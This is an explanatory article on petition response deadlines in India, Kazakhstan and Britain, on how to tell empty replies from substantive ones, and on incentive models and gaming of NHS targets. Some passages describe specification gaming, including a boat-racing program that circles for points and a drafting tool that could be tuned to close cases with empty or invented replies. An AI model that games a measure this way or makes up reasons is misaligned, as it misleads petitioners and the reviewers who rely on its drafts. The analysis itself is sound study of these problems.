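# Response deadlines and empty replies when AI answers citizen petitions

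## How a petition is answered and what stops the clock

Many governments have promised, by law or internal rule, to answer each request, complaint or appeal from the public within a fixed time. India calls such a message a grievance, Kazakhstan and Russia call it an appeal, and British ministries call it correspondence. All of these are petitions in the broad sense of messages from the public that an authority must answer. Officials have long written the answers themselves, often from templates, but some now use drafting tools, in which a language model writes a proposed reply for an official to send.

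Deadlines have long raised the worry that an authority with three weeks to answer will send a courteous letter that settles nothing instead of investigating, and drafting software has made such letters very easy to produce. A letter like this is an empty reply, meaning that it meets the formal requirements but does not decide, explain or act on what the person asked. A substantive reply answers each point with a decision, a checkable reason or an action, and a reasoned refusal counts as one. Hollow compliance means meeting deadlines with empty replies. Few researchers have measured AI-drafted replies to petitions directly, so most of the evidence comes from letters written by humans, from AI systems doing other work, or from theory.

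### From receipt to appeal

Suppose a retired woman in India stops receiving her monthly pension, which comes from a central government scheme that her state government administers. She can complain through the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), an online portal that connects the central ministries with the state governments. The Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG) oversees the portal and sets out each step of the procedure in its *Comprehensive guidelines for handling the Public Grievances* (2024).

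She may file on the website, in a mobile app, at a local service centre or by post. Since May 2026 she can also speak her complaint to a voice chatbot, according to the Press Information Bureau's government briefing *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026). The system issues a registration number to track the case and routes the complaint by category to a Grievance Redressal Officer, one of about 109,000 officials who handle such cases. An officer who receives it by mistake must forward it within 48 hours and may not close it with a note that it does not concern the office. Because the scheme is a central one, the ministry may not pass this case to the state government for disposal. It must get the facts from the state agency and make the final decision itself.

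The officer then investigates what happened and what the authority can do about it. The payment may have stopped because the pensioner missed a proof of life, because her bank changed her account number, or because a clerk recorded her as dead. Her complaint will not contain the answer, and the officer's own files may not either. If papers are missing, the officer must ask her for them through the portal or by telephone. DARPG made this explicit after noticing that officers sometimes closed cases by remarking that a document was not available. If a genuine effort fails, the officer may still close the case as "Closed due to insufficient information", and a call centre tells the petitioner to file again. Kazakhstan's Administrative Procedural and Process-Related Code makes a complete and objective study of the facts a legal duty. In many cases, officials there must also let the petitioner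 comment on a preliminary decision before they adopt it.

Someone must write a reply whether or not the officer has found the answer in time. In India the reply is an Action Taken Report, with any order that the officer relied on attached. A refusal needs a "valid and speaking reason", meaning a self-explanatory one. British practice shows how replies can be drafted separately from any investigation. In Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens*, a former civil servant who drafted perhaps 100 ministerial replies recalls that each policy team kept a script of bullet points already cleared for public use. Drafters picked the most relevant ones, and the letter often answered only part of the question. This is one person's recollection of letters that humans wrote, but a language model can also easily select and join approved sentences.

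A reviewer is the official who checks, edits and sends a draft. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Handling Correspondence* (2021), which binds British departments, ministers sign most replies to members of Parliament, while officials answer letters that come directly from the public. The Indian procedure has no step in which a second official reads the reply before it goes out, so the officer who investigated the complaint may both write and review it. Each ministry's nodal officer, who coordinates grievances, must still check the quality of disposals, and senior officials should examine them weekly.

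The officer then files the report and closes the case on the system. India calls this closure "disposal". The pensioner receives a text message or an email, and a call centre may ring to ask whether she is satisfied. DARPG's procedure exempts several kinds of closure from that call, including reasoned refusals and cases closed for lack of information, but under another paragraph of the same guidelines, operators call every petitioner whose case has closed.

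If she is dissatisfied, she can appeal once, through the portal or during the call. The officer next in seniority must take an independent view, ordinarily within 30 days, and the case then closes only when that officer disposes of the appeal. Even if both replies arrive on time, she could wait more than seven weeks and still have no pension.

### Why governments set deadlines

Indian central ministries took an average of 157 days to dispose of a grievance in 2014, according to the Press Information Bureau. By 2025, the average had fallen to 15 days. This average measures the time until a grievance is closed, so a pensioner whose grievance is closed sooner may not be paid sooner.

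In Kazakhstan, part of the problem was weak oversight. Before the government launched e-Otinish, its single online platform for petitions, in July 2022, each agency received and registered petitions through its own channels, and other agencies could do little to check on progress, according to eGov.kz's *eOtinish* (2026). The growing number of petitions has since added to the strain. Petitions rose from 2.2 million in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to *Potential and Effectiveness of Introducing Artificial Intelligence in the e-Otinish System* (2025), a note in Russian to the country's AI ministry by A. K. Utepbergenova, a documentation specialist in the Burabay district. She attributes some delays to staff sorting and assigning petitions by hand.

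Government bodies often reply late even when they have a time limit. The Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026) reports that British departments and agencies received 181,927 letters from members of Parliament and peers in 2025, many of them passed on from constituents, and answered 71% within 20 working days. The immigration and border services received about a third of the letters and answered 89% of theirs on time, compared with roughly 62% for the rest of government. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension, answered 36% on time.

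Deadlines also let petitioners hold an authority to account. Without a deadline, an official can refuse a request by never replying, which leaves the petitioner with no decision to challenge. Under Kazakhstan's law, silence counts as a refusal once the deadline passes, and the petitioner can complain to a higher body. Deadlines also give supervisors a number they can check without opening any files. A deadline metric is any figure for how quickly or punctually an office answers or closes petitions.

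### The time limits compared

| System | Limit | Room for delay | What completes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, CPGRAMS | 21 days; 3 days for urgent cases | Interim reply with a reason and an expected date | The officer's final report; an appeal undoes the closure |
| Kazakhstan, e-Otinish | 15 working days from receipt | Up to two months, by reasoned decision | A written decision |
| Britain, correspondence | At most 20 working days, from the day after receipt | Late replies happen, but a holding reply leaves the deadline unchanged | A substantive reply |
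| Britain, freedom of information | 20 working days | Further time to weigh the public interest | Disclosure or a refusal |
| Russia, Federal Law 59-FZ as enacted in 2006 | 30 days from registration | Up to 30 more days, with notice to the petitioner | A written answer |

India cut its limit from 30 days to 21 in August 2024, and 21 days was still the government's stated limit in August 2026. The Kazakh figures come from the code as it stood in March 2026. In Britain, the Cabinet Office last updated its guide in September 2024, with a new foreword, and the *Government Correspondence Hub* still lists a target of 20 working days. Britain handles complaints separately, so a pensioner's letter about a stopped payment would normally count in the correspondence figures only if her member of Parliament took it up.

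Some of these limits are closer than they look because they are counted in different units. Utepbergenova describes the Kazakh limit as 15 days, but under the code these are working days, so the limit is three calendar weeks. India's limit of 21 days is the same length if those are calendar days. Britain's 20 working days make four weeks.

The systems differ more in their rules for extensions than in their basic time limits. In Kazakhstan, the head of the authority or a deputy must sign a reasoned decision to extend, tell the petitioner within three working days, and face disciplinary proceedings if the extension is unjustified. In India, DARPG asks only for an interim reply that gives a reason and an expected date. It does not require a superior to approve the delay or limit how long the delay can last.

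China's 12345 hotlines, which take complaints mainly by telephone, are hard to fit into the table because cities set many of their deadlines in local rules. Since 2019, Beijing has ranked its subdistricts and townships partly on whether callers confirm that the authority solved the problem when the hotline calls them back.

### What stops the clock

The count of days could plausibly end with a reply, a transfer to another office, an interim reply, or a solution to the problem. In every system in the table, a document ends it. Indian officials speak of redressing a grievance, and sometimes the remedy does accompany the document. The Press Information Bureau describes a man who complained about a dangerous stretch of highway in Rajkot and saw barricades, warning signs and traffic marshals within four days. But the system records the officer's own report that the matter is resolved, and the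 petitioner can contradict it only afterwards, by giving feedback or appealing.

Transferring a petition can restart the deadline. In Kazakhstan, an authority that lacks competence must forward the petition within three working days, and the receiving authority opens a new procedure with its own 15 working days. British departments treat a transferred letter as if the writer had sent it to them directly, which appears to have the same effect. If so, two departments could negotiate over a letter from the public for six working days before the 20 working days for a reply begin. India forbids officers to close a case on the grounds that it belongs elsewhere. The practice may continue despite the ban, since the government plans to use AI in the next version of CPGRAMS to identify cases of "disposal through transfer or closure without effective resolution".

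Interim replies have the most varied effects. Under Cabinet Office rules, a holding reply, a letter that apologises for the delay and promises a full answer later, neither clears a case nor counts towards a department's performance. In India an interim reply ordinarily leaves the case open, but DARPG lets officers close corruption complaints with one, as far as the petitioner is concerned, while the inquiry continues.

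Under British freedom of information law, an authority may take longer to respond when it must weigh the case for disclosure against the case for secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, examined 85 such requests to the Cabinet Office, drawn from complaints it closed between February 2024 and January 2025. The Cabinet Office had answered 25 on time and formally extended the deadline for 42. It was late on the other 18, with no evidence of a formal extension, though the wait can feel the same to the requester either way. People who complain are not representative of everyone who makes a request, so these proportions are a poor guide to how the department handles requests in general.

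Most systems set a deadline for the reply but not for the remedy. Kazakhstan comes closest to setting both, since an authority there ordinarily has five working days to carry out a decision after adopting it. A decision to restore the pension would therefore start a second deadline, but a refusal would not, because there would be nothing to carry out. There are fair reasons to set a deadline only for the reply. Officials control when they reply, but a remedy may depend on a court, a budget or another agency. Some petitioners also ask for things the law does not allow, and those cases should end with a prompt, well-reasoned refusal.

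### Language models and specification gaming

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeating this prediction, adding one piece at a time. Developers train it further, often on human judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and keeps a suitable tone. Given the pensioner's complaint and a request for a polite official answer, a current model produces a fluent letter in seconds. The letter can mention her name, the date of the last payment and the hardship she describes, because these are all in her complaint. The model cannot reliably explain why the payment stopped unless someone connects it to the pension records or an official supplies the finding. It therefore saves far more time on drafting than on investigation. Utepbergenova proposes that models write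 template replies to common petitions on e-Otinish, and that the official only check that the text is specific and up to date before sending it.

Specification gaming, a term from AI research, means scoring well on a stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. A program had learned to play a boat racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the course, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, colliding with other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

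If a ministry judges its petition office by the share of cases closed within 21 days, an officer with no time to trace the missing pension can game the measure by sending an empty reply. A drafting tool could do the same if its developers tuned it for quick closures.

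## How to tell an empty reply from a substantive one

An officer who sends an empty reply just to meet a deadline leaves evidence, because the letter stays on file with the petition. Anyone who reads both can usually tell whether the letter settled anything.

An empty reply does not decide, explain or act on anything the petitioner asked. A reply that does any of these things for even one request is not wholly empty, though it may still be poor. Many real replies are substantive about some requests and empty about others, so it makes sense to judge each request separately.

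Five tests turn the definition into questions.

1. Coverage: does the reply answer every point that the petitioner raised?
2. Decision: does it state what the authority has decided?
3. Reasons: does it give reasons particular to this case?
4. Action: does it name an action, the person who will take it and a date?
5. Swap: would the letter fit another petitioner's case unchanged? Here a yes counts against it.

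Details copied from the petition can make a reply look personal, so the reader should strike them out before applying the swap test. The test then covers only what the office itself added.

### Four replies to one pensioner

Suppose the pensioner from the previous section asks the ministry why her payments stopped in March, whether it will restart them, and whether it will pay the missed months. Here are four invented replies, all sent within India's 21-day deadline.

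The first is an acknowledgement: "Thank you for writing to us. We take every grievance seriously and have noted yours for appropriate action."

Another officer transfers the case and replies, "Your grievance concerns the State Social Welfare Department. We have forwarded it there, and you may contact that office directly."

A third writes a sympathetic letter of 400 words. He greets her by name and regrets the hardship she has suffered since her last payment in February. He describes the scheme's history and aims and lists the usual causes of an interruption, such as a missed proof of life or a changed account number. He closes with a helpline number and good wishes.

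The last officer refuses: "We stopped your pension on 1 March because you now draw a railway family pension, and this scheme excludes anyone with another government pension. We will not restart it or pay the missed months."

| Reply | Words | Coverage | Decision | Reasons | Action | Fits only her case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 18 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Transfer | 20 | No | Only on who should answer | No | Forwarding, with no person or date | No |
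| Sympathetic letter | 400 | Mentions all three points, answers none | No | General causes only | No | No, once her own details come out |
| Refusal | 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None due | Yes |

The sympathetic letter is the reply a hurried reader is most likely to mistake for a substantive one, because it mentions every subject she raised. It lists things that might have gone wrong but doesn't say which of them did. The refusal is curt and unwelcome, but it shows her exactly what to dispute. If she draws no railway pension, she can say so on appeal. It does not fail the action test, because a refusal leaves the ministry with nothing to carry out. The officer should still have told her how to appeal, and could easily have added a kind sentence.

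Length and warmth are poor guides to substance, yet people respond strongly to warmth when they judge official letters. In *Citizen Evaluations of Legislator–Constituent Communication*, Costa (2020) asked Americans to rate an email from a state legislator to a constituent. The email either answered the constituent's question or gave contact details for someone else. Some versions greeted the constituent by name and invited them to write again, and the stated delay varied at random from 1 to 30 days. About 1,000 people took part in each of two experiments. According to Costa's online appendix, the friendly touches raised ratings of overall quality by 9.0 points in one experiment and 6.1 in the other, from a baseline of about 53. Answering the question made no detectable difference in either experiment, even to how helpful people found the email. Each day of delay lowered ratings by roughly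 a third of a point, so in the first experiment the friendly touches offset about 25 days of waiting.

These raters were reading replies meant for someone else and had no pension at stake. A referral with contact details is also more useful than an empty reply. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a satisfied reader has received an answer. Content, tone and delay together explained only 5% and 2% of the variation in the quality ratings, so most of the variation came from other factors.

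### Cases that strain the definition

A refusal is substantive if it gives the petitioner a decision and a reason he can check. For example, a man may ask a ministry to overturn a court judgment. The reply that only a higher court can do this is substantive, even though he gets nothing he wanted. "We regret that we are unable to assist" is empty because he cannot tell from it whether the ministry lacks the power, considered his case and rejected it, or never looked at it. A plain "no" gives him a decision but no reason, so it also falls short.

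A holding reply can pass the action test but fail the decision test. The Cabinet Office tells departments that a holding reply should give the reason for the delay, the action under way and the date when the writer can expect an answer. Such a reply leaves the matter undecided, which is harmless while the case stays open, but it becomes an empty reply if the office uses it to close the case. The tests should therefore be applied to whichever reply the office counts as meeting the deadline.

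A correct referral settles only whose job it is to answer. British departments must transfer letters themselves, and the department that first received a letter stays responsible until another accepts it. A department may send a member of the public elsewhere only if it also gives a substantive reply. Under rules like these, a referral brings the case closer to an answer. The transfer in the pensioner's case did not, because the ministry that forwarded her grievance was the body that had to decide it.

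Read literally, the swap test would fail a standard reply even when 10,000 people send the same letter. If they all object to the closure of a railway line, one reply that gives the decision and the reasons for it can properly serve them all, and the Cabinet Office allows a standard reply to "identical or similar campaign letters". It is better to compare the petition with one that differs in a fact or request that ought to change the answer. If one of the 10,000 adds that she uses a wheelchair and has no other accessible route to hospital, she has raised a new point, and the standard reply is empty on that point.

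None of the five tests can detect a broken promise. Suppose an officer writes that the pension stopped because a clerk entered the wrong account number, and that Mr Rao in the payments section will restart it and pay the arrears by 15 June. The letter passes all five even if no money has come by July, and only the payment records or the pensioner can reveal the failure. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, written for English councils, says councils should reply once they know the answer, without waiting until the remedy is complete, and should then track the outstanding actions and keep the person informed. This seems sensible, since people would otherwise wait for news the council already had, but it means somebody has to keep checking after the case closes.

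### How existing standards compare

British institutions have written several standards for an adequate reply, which disagree most about coverage. The Cabinet Office calls a reply substantive if it answers "all or most of the points or questions raised", so an official can meet the definition without answering the most important question. A former civil servant writing for Public Digital thinks many replies, perhaps most, fall well short even of this guidance. Civil Service World's *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* describes the drafter's real job as producing a response that is "approved, defensible and on time", and an empty reply can meet all three criteria.

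The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman is stricter and expects councils to address every point in a complaint. Failure to do so is also the main reason that complaints escalate to the Housing Ombudsman, according to an Inside Housing training guide for social landlords.

Courts don't require a decision-maker to answer every point. In *Re Poyser and Mills' Arbitration* (1963), Mr Justice Megaw held that reasons must deal with "the substantial points that have been raised". *Reasons* (Goudie, 2025) reports a 2025 High Court ruling on a planning appeal, in which the judge repeated that a decision-maker need reach conclusions only on the principal controversial issues. This lower standard makes sense in planning cases, because an inspector may face hundreds of pages of objections and a court has to decide whether to undo the whole decision. But a pensioner who asks three questions can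 reasonably expect three answers. For ordinary petitions, answering every point is the better default, though an officer may group minor points together.

The courts' standard for giving reasons is close to the tests. In a 2004 planning case, Lord Brown said that reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand why the decision went as it did. A later judge quoted this passage in the National Archives' *Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government v Proudfoot Properties Ltd*. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, cites an earlier judgment that the purpose of reasons is to let the losing party know why they lost and consider an appeal. The 34-word refusal would serve that purpose, unlike the 400-word letter. These rulings concern planning decisions and tribunals, where the law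 requires reasons, and they do not automatically govern every letter from a ministry.

Reasons also matter even when they would not change the outcome. The Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman (2024) examined a complaint from a man after Belfast City Council decided not to take enforcement action over a structure his neighbour had put up in the garden. The ombudsman was satisfied that the council would have reached the same decision, but still found maladministration because the council had not given full and accurate reasons and had left the man uncertain and frustrated.

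Under ombudsman guidance, an English council's final reply should set out in writing how the council understood the complaint, what it decided and why, any remedy, any outstanding actions and the route to the ombudsman. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Writing and communicating your final response* also recommends explaining what happened, setting out what should have happened, and comparing the two. Nobody can do this without investigating first. For apologies, the same guide advises against "I'm sorry you feel like that" and recommends "I'm sorry X happened", which commits the office to a fact.

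The standards are not equally binding. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman offers its code as guidance, but may find maladministration if a council departs from it without good reason. Local Government Lawyer's *Government declines to make Complaint Handling Code* reports that the government rejected the ombudsman's request to make the code mandatory, saying councils are best placed to decide for themselves. The Housing Ombudsman's parallel code for social landlords, *The Complaint Handling Code*, has been a legal requirement since April 2024.

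### How researchers score replies and how far raters agree

Political scientists have faced the same problem when they write to officials under invented names and grade the replies. Costa's appendix lists the grading rules of 18 such studies, three of which have no measure of content. Dynes, Hassell and Miles counted the words in the reply, which would score the sympathetic letter far above the refusal. Adman and Jansson, who wrote to Swedish officials, counted how many of their three questions the official answered, which is close to the coverage test. Grohs, Adam and Knill gave up to eight points for content and, separately, up to three for courtesy and thoroughness, so a friendly tone could not raise the content score.

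Two field experiments on Chinese officials' replies show that how a reply is classified depends on the rule used. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, counted any reply that was not automated as a response, even a request for more information, and then coded its content separately as a deferral, a referral or direct information. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sorted replies into informative and uninformative. The 54 uninformative replies included some in which officials wrote only that they had "accepted" the request. The pensioner's acknowledgement would count as a response under the first study's rule and as uninformative under the second's.

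A grading rule is of little use if two readers apply it differently. The closest measurement of agreement between readers comes from a task other than answering petitions, in which AI answered the public's questions about computer security. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2024), four researchers each graded the same 72 answers from a GPT model. They measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. After three rounds of grading, kappa was 0.76 for directness, 0.73 for accuracy and 0.63 for thoroughness. All four agreed every time on whether an answer was relevant.

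The researchers considered this substantial agreement, which suggests that trained people can grade replies fairly consistently. Thoroughness, the quality nearest to coverage, was the hardest to agree on. The same is plausibly true of petitions, since readers must first decide how many points a rambling letter contains. The security researchers had advantages that a ministry might lack, since they knew the subject, practised together and consulted a colleague when unsure. A ministry that adopted the five tests would have to measure agreement on its own letters before relying on the scores. If its human raters disagreed, an AI grader, a model used to score replies, could hardly do better than match them.

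### Empty replies and false replies

Suppose the pensioner has never drawn a railway pension, and the officer or the drafting tool took that detail from another woman's file or made it up. The reason for the refusal is then false, but every score in the table stays the same, because the reply still covers her three points, states a decision and gives a reason that appears specific to her.

A false refusal is worse than an empty acknowledgement. After an acknowledgement, the petitioner still knows that nobody has answered her. A false refusal may persuade her to give up money she is owed, or force her to use her one appeal to disprove a record that does not exist. But a wrong date in an otherwise correct answer does less harm than no answer at all. *Complaint Handling Guidance*, from the British tax authority HMRC, includes a staff checklist that covers the two faults separately, with one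 question on whether staff have answered all the points and another on whether the response is accurate in all respects.

Anyone can spot an empty reply by comparing it with the petition, but a reviewer has to check the pension file to find a false reason. The reviewer has little cause to do that when the letter reads well.

The closest evidence on such errors in AI drafts comes from a related task, answering the public's questions about government services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 pairs of questions and answers built from the British government's website. The models rarely declined to answer, wrote at length and varied widely in accuracy. The researchers warn that the harm from a wrong answer would probably go unnoticed, because the person who trusted it may never learn it was wrong. Their questions were about published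 rules, whereas a reply to the pensioner depends on her own records.

A model can also answer some questions accurately and still make up answers to others. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and found that high accuracy did not mean a model would indicate when it lacked an answer. The city's advisers had told them that a model may fail to answer, provided it makes its limits clear. In the pensioner's case, such a model would leave a visible gap in the draft where the reason should go. The draft would fail the reasons test, and the reviewer would know what to look up before sending it.

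## Why a deadline can reward empty replies, and when it improves service

A reviewer who finds a gap in a draft must spend time looking up the missing fact, and a supervisor who sees only the deadline metric will never notice that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asking how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. They note that homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although late building work is common and can badly disrupt a household. They explain that a homeowner cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to neglect them.

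### Rewarding one task among several

The same model fits a petition office if investigation takes the place of careful building work. It makes four assumptions.

- An officer divides effort between investigating, t₁, and replying on time, t₂. The ministry cannot measure t₁. It sees only a punctuality score, x = μ(t₂) + ε, which rises with t₂ but includes some random error, ε.
- The officer's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each point of the score.
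- The burden of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on total effort, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. The officer will willingly do a certain amount of work, T, for the fixed wage alone.
- The value of the work to the public, B(t₁, t₂), rises with both kinds of effort, but B(0, t₂) = 0. In other words, prompt replies are worth nothing without any investigation.

Under these assumptions the best value of α is zero. If the ministry sets it higher, an hour spent on punctuality earns the officer something, while an equally tiring hour of investigation earns nothing, so he stops investigating. He may work longer than before, but the public gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will follow an instruction to split T sensibly between the two tasks. This result holds even for an officer who is indifferent to risk, whereas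 economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

Unlike officers in the model, real officials seldom earn a bonus for each letter. The pressure on them comes more from rankings, reprimands and promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to piece rates and commissions. The result also depends heavily on the third and fourth assumptions. If officers would do almost nothing without a deadline, T is close to zero and a fixed wage buys very little. If a prompt reply has some value even without an investigation, rewarding promptness does less damage and may do good.

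The two tasks may also help each other. In a more general version of the model, where the officer puts some effort into both tasks but the ministry still measures only punctuality, the best reward is

α = (B₂ − B₁C₁₂/C₁₁) / (1 + rσ²(C₂₂ − C₁₂²/C₁₁))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more investigation and a little more punctuality, respectively. The officer's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random error in the score. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task grows more burdensome as the officer does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much extra work on one task makes extra work on the other more burdensome. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours, which lowers the best reward for punctuality, and negative when one task makes the other easier, which raises it. For example, an officer who rings the pensioner on the first day may find the case easier to investigate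 because the pensioner still has her bank letters and remembers the dates.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A petition office could set strict deadlines for a clerk to register and acknowledge petitions, and give investigators no daily quota. That would protect investigation, but somebody would still have to decide how long a petitioner can reasonably wait for the result.

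### An office with 100 petitions

A hypothetical office shows how a drafting tool changes the incentive. The office has 100 petitions to answer and 100 staff hours before they are due. Investigating a petition takes 2.5 hours and writing the letter takes half an hour. Every petition needs an investigation, so a reply without one is empty.

Writing all 100 letters takes 50 hours. The remaining 50 hours are enough to investigate 20 petitions, and the other 80 people receive empty replies. If a drafting tool cuts writing to three minutes per letter, the letters take 5 hours and the office can investigate 38 petitions.

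The gain disappears if managers respond by halving staff hours. It also disappears, as a share of petitions, if the number of petitions doubles. That could happen because the public can use language models too.

| Situation | Staff hours | Petitions | Hours of writing | Investigated | Share investigated | Answered on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafting tool | 100 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% | 100% |
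| Drafting tool | 100 | 100 | 5 | 38 | 38% | 100% |
| Drafting tool, half the staff hours | 50 | 100 | 5 | 18 | 18% | 100% |
| Drafting tool, twice the petitions | 100 | 200 | 10 | 36 | 18% | 100% |

The table calculates the number of investigations as (H − wN)/v, where H is staff hours, N is the number of petitions, and w and v are the hours needed to write one letter and investigate one petition. With the tool, the office needs 55 hours to investigate the same 20 petitions as before, so a manager could cut 45% of the staff time without making the service worse. Any deeper cut would reduce the number of investigations below 20, but the deadline metric would stay at 100% as long as at least 5 hours remained.

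The office can now answer everyone on time, with no investigation, in those 5 hours instead of 50. The tool also shortens the work on substantive replies, but by much less. A substantive reply takes 2.55 hours instead of 3, which is 15% less time, while an empty one takes 3 minutes instead of 30, which is 90% less. A substantive reply used to take 6 times as long as an empty one and now takes 51 times as long. Managers determine which kind the office sends when they decide how to use the hours the tool saves.

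Three minutes is also very little time for a reviewer to read a draft, let alone check it against the pension file. If checking took another 27 minutes per letter, the tool would save no time and the office would again investigate only 20 petitions. Some real petitions need no investigation because a published rule answers them, and the tool could produce a substantive reply to those in minutes.

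### Signs of gaming in the records

If officers are gaming a deadline, their records should show many cases closed just before it and few just after. Suppose a ministry counts the share of petitions answered within 21 days. A reply on day 2 earns the same credit as one on day 21, so officers have little reason to close a case early and a strong reason to close it by day 21, whatever they have found.

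A cluster of replies near the deadline proves little by itself, since honest officers also finish work when it is due. The cluster is more suspicious if its replies are emptier than those sent a week earlier. AI drafting may also shift the cluster earlier, because an officer who can produce an empty letter in three minutes can send it on the first day. In an office that uses AI, many very early closures may therefore be as worrying as many late ones.

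If offices are gaming a deadline, they would send more interim replies where these pause or extend the limit than where they don't count, as in British ministerial correspondence. Many of the replies that pause or extend the limit would come in the last few days before it, especially in cases that need long investigations.

Legitimate transfers should mostly happen early, because an officer can often see at once that a petition belongs elsewhere. An office that transfers its hardest cases late is probably passing on work it cannot finish. Late transfers are more tempting where the receiving office gets a new deadline, as in Kazakhstan.

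People who receive empty replies may write again. This should raise the reopening rate, which is the share of closed cases that return by appeal, reopening or a repeat petition on the same matter. If the office registers each repeat petition as a new case and closes it quickly, it closes more cases without dealing with more problems. The reopening rate can also rise because filing has become easier, and a low rate may only mean that people have given up.

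A fifth sign is a long wait for petitions that are already late. Once a case has missed the deadline, further delay does not lower the on-time percentage, so an officer trying to raise that percentage will work on cases that can still meet the deadline, and the late ones may wait for months. No single sign is conclusive, but several appearing together soon after a ministry tightens its target would be strong evidence.

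### What happened when England tightened its health targets

England's health service can be used to test these predictions, because the government increased the pressure at a known time and the rest of the United Kingdom did not follow. The case involves people working to a time limit, without AI or petitions. From 2001, the Department of Health published star ratings for health service organisations (trusts), based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers whose trusts did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compared the reported results up to 2004 with the evidence of gaming.

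The reported improvements were large. A target dating from 1996 required ambulance crews to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% by the end of the year. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using the service.

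At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost nobody had been waiting more than 12 months for planned admission. The share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. This is good evidence that the targets changed something, but the English figure came from the hospitals that the government was rating.

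Several of the predicted signs appeared. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of responses falls unevenly from minute to minute. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had recorded responses taking between eight and nine minutes as taking less than eight. Trusts also applied the definition of a life-threatening emergency very differently, and the share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

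Emergency departments also had a peak, at four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so the official wait started late. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Hospitals also had a separate 12-hour limit for moving emergency patients from a trolley into a bed, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A petition officer who records a transfer or an acknowledgement as an answer does something similar.

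Patients' accounts were also less favourable than the official record. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, though a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

In the case closest to the multitask model, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

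Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organisations examined. They also suspected that gaming spread as honest managers learned that they lost out by not joining in. A supervisor who hears that an office has met its target cannot tell whether it served everyone well, neglected unmeasured work, defeated the target's purpose or falsified its figures.

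### Fewer deaths under the four-hour limit

A target may leave patients better off even when staff distort their work to meet it. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) tested this for the four-hour limit in emergency departments, using 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Hospitals were then supposed to admit, transfer or discharge 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed that target in a given week was fined the equivalent of about $300 for each patient who exceeded the limit, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

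The target applied throughout England and there were no systematic records of earlier waits, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they used the very large spike in waiting times just before the four-hour limit. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits they assumed the target had not affected, those below 180 minutes and above 400, and used it to estimate how the waits in between would have been distributed without the target. They then used similar curves for admissions and deaths, and adjusted for the different risks of the patients whom staff had moved under the limit.

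They estimated that the target cut waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target saved an average of 59 minutes. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, and deaths within a year fell by about 3%. In the version published in 2023, Gruber and colleagues report the same 21 minutes and 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of the research, *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, reports that one-year mortality fell from 9% to 8.7%, which it calculates meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

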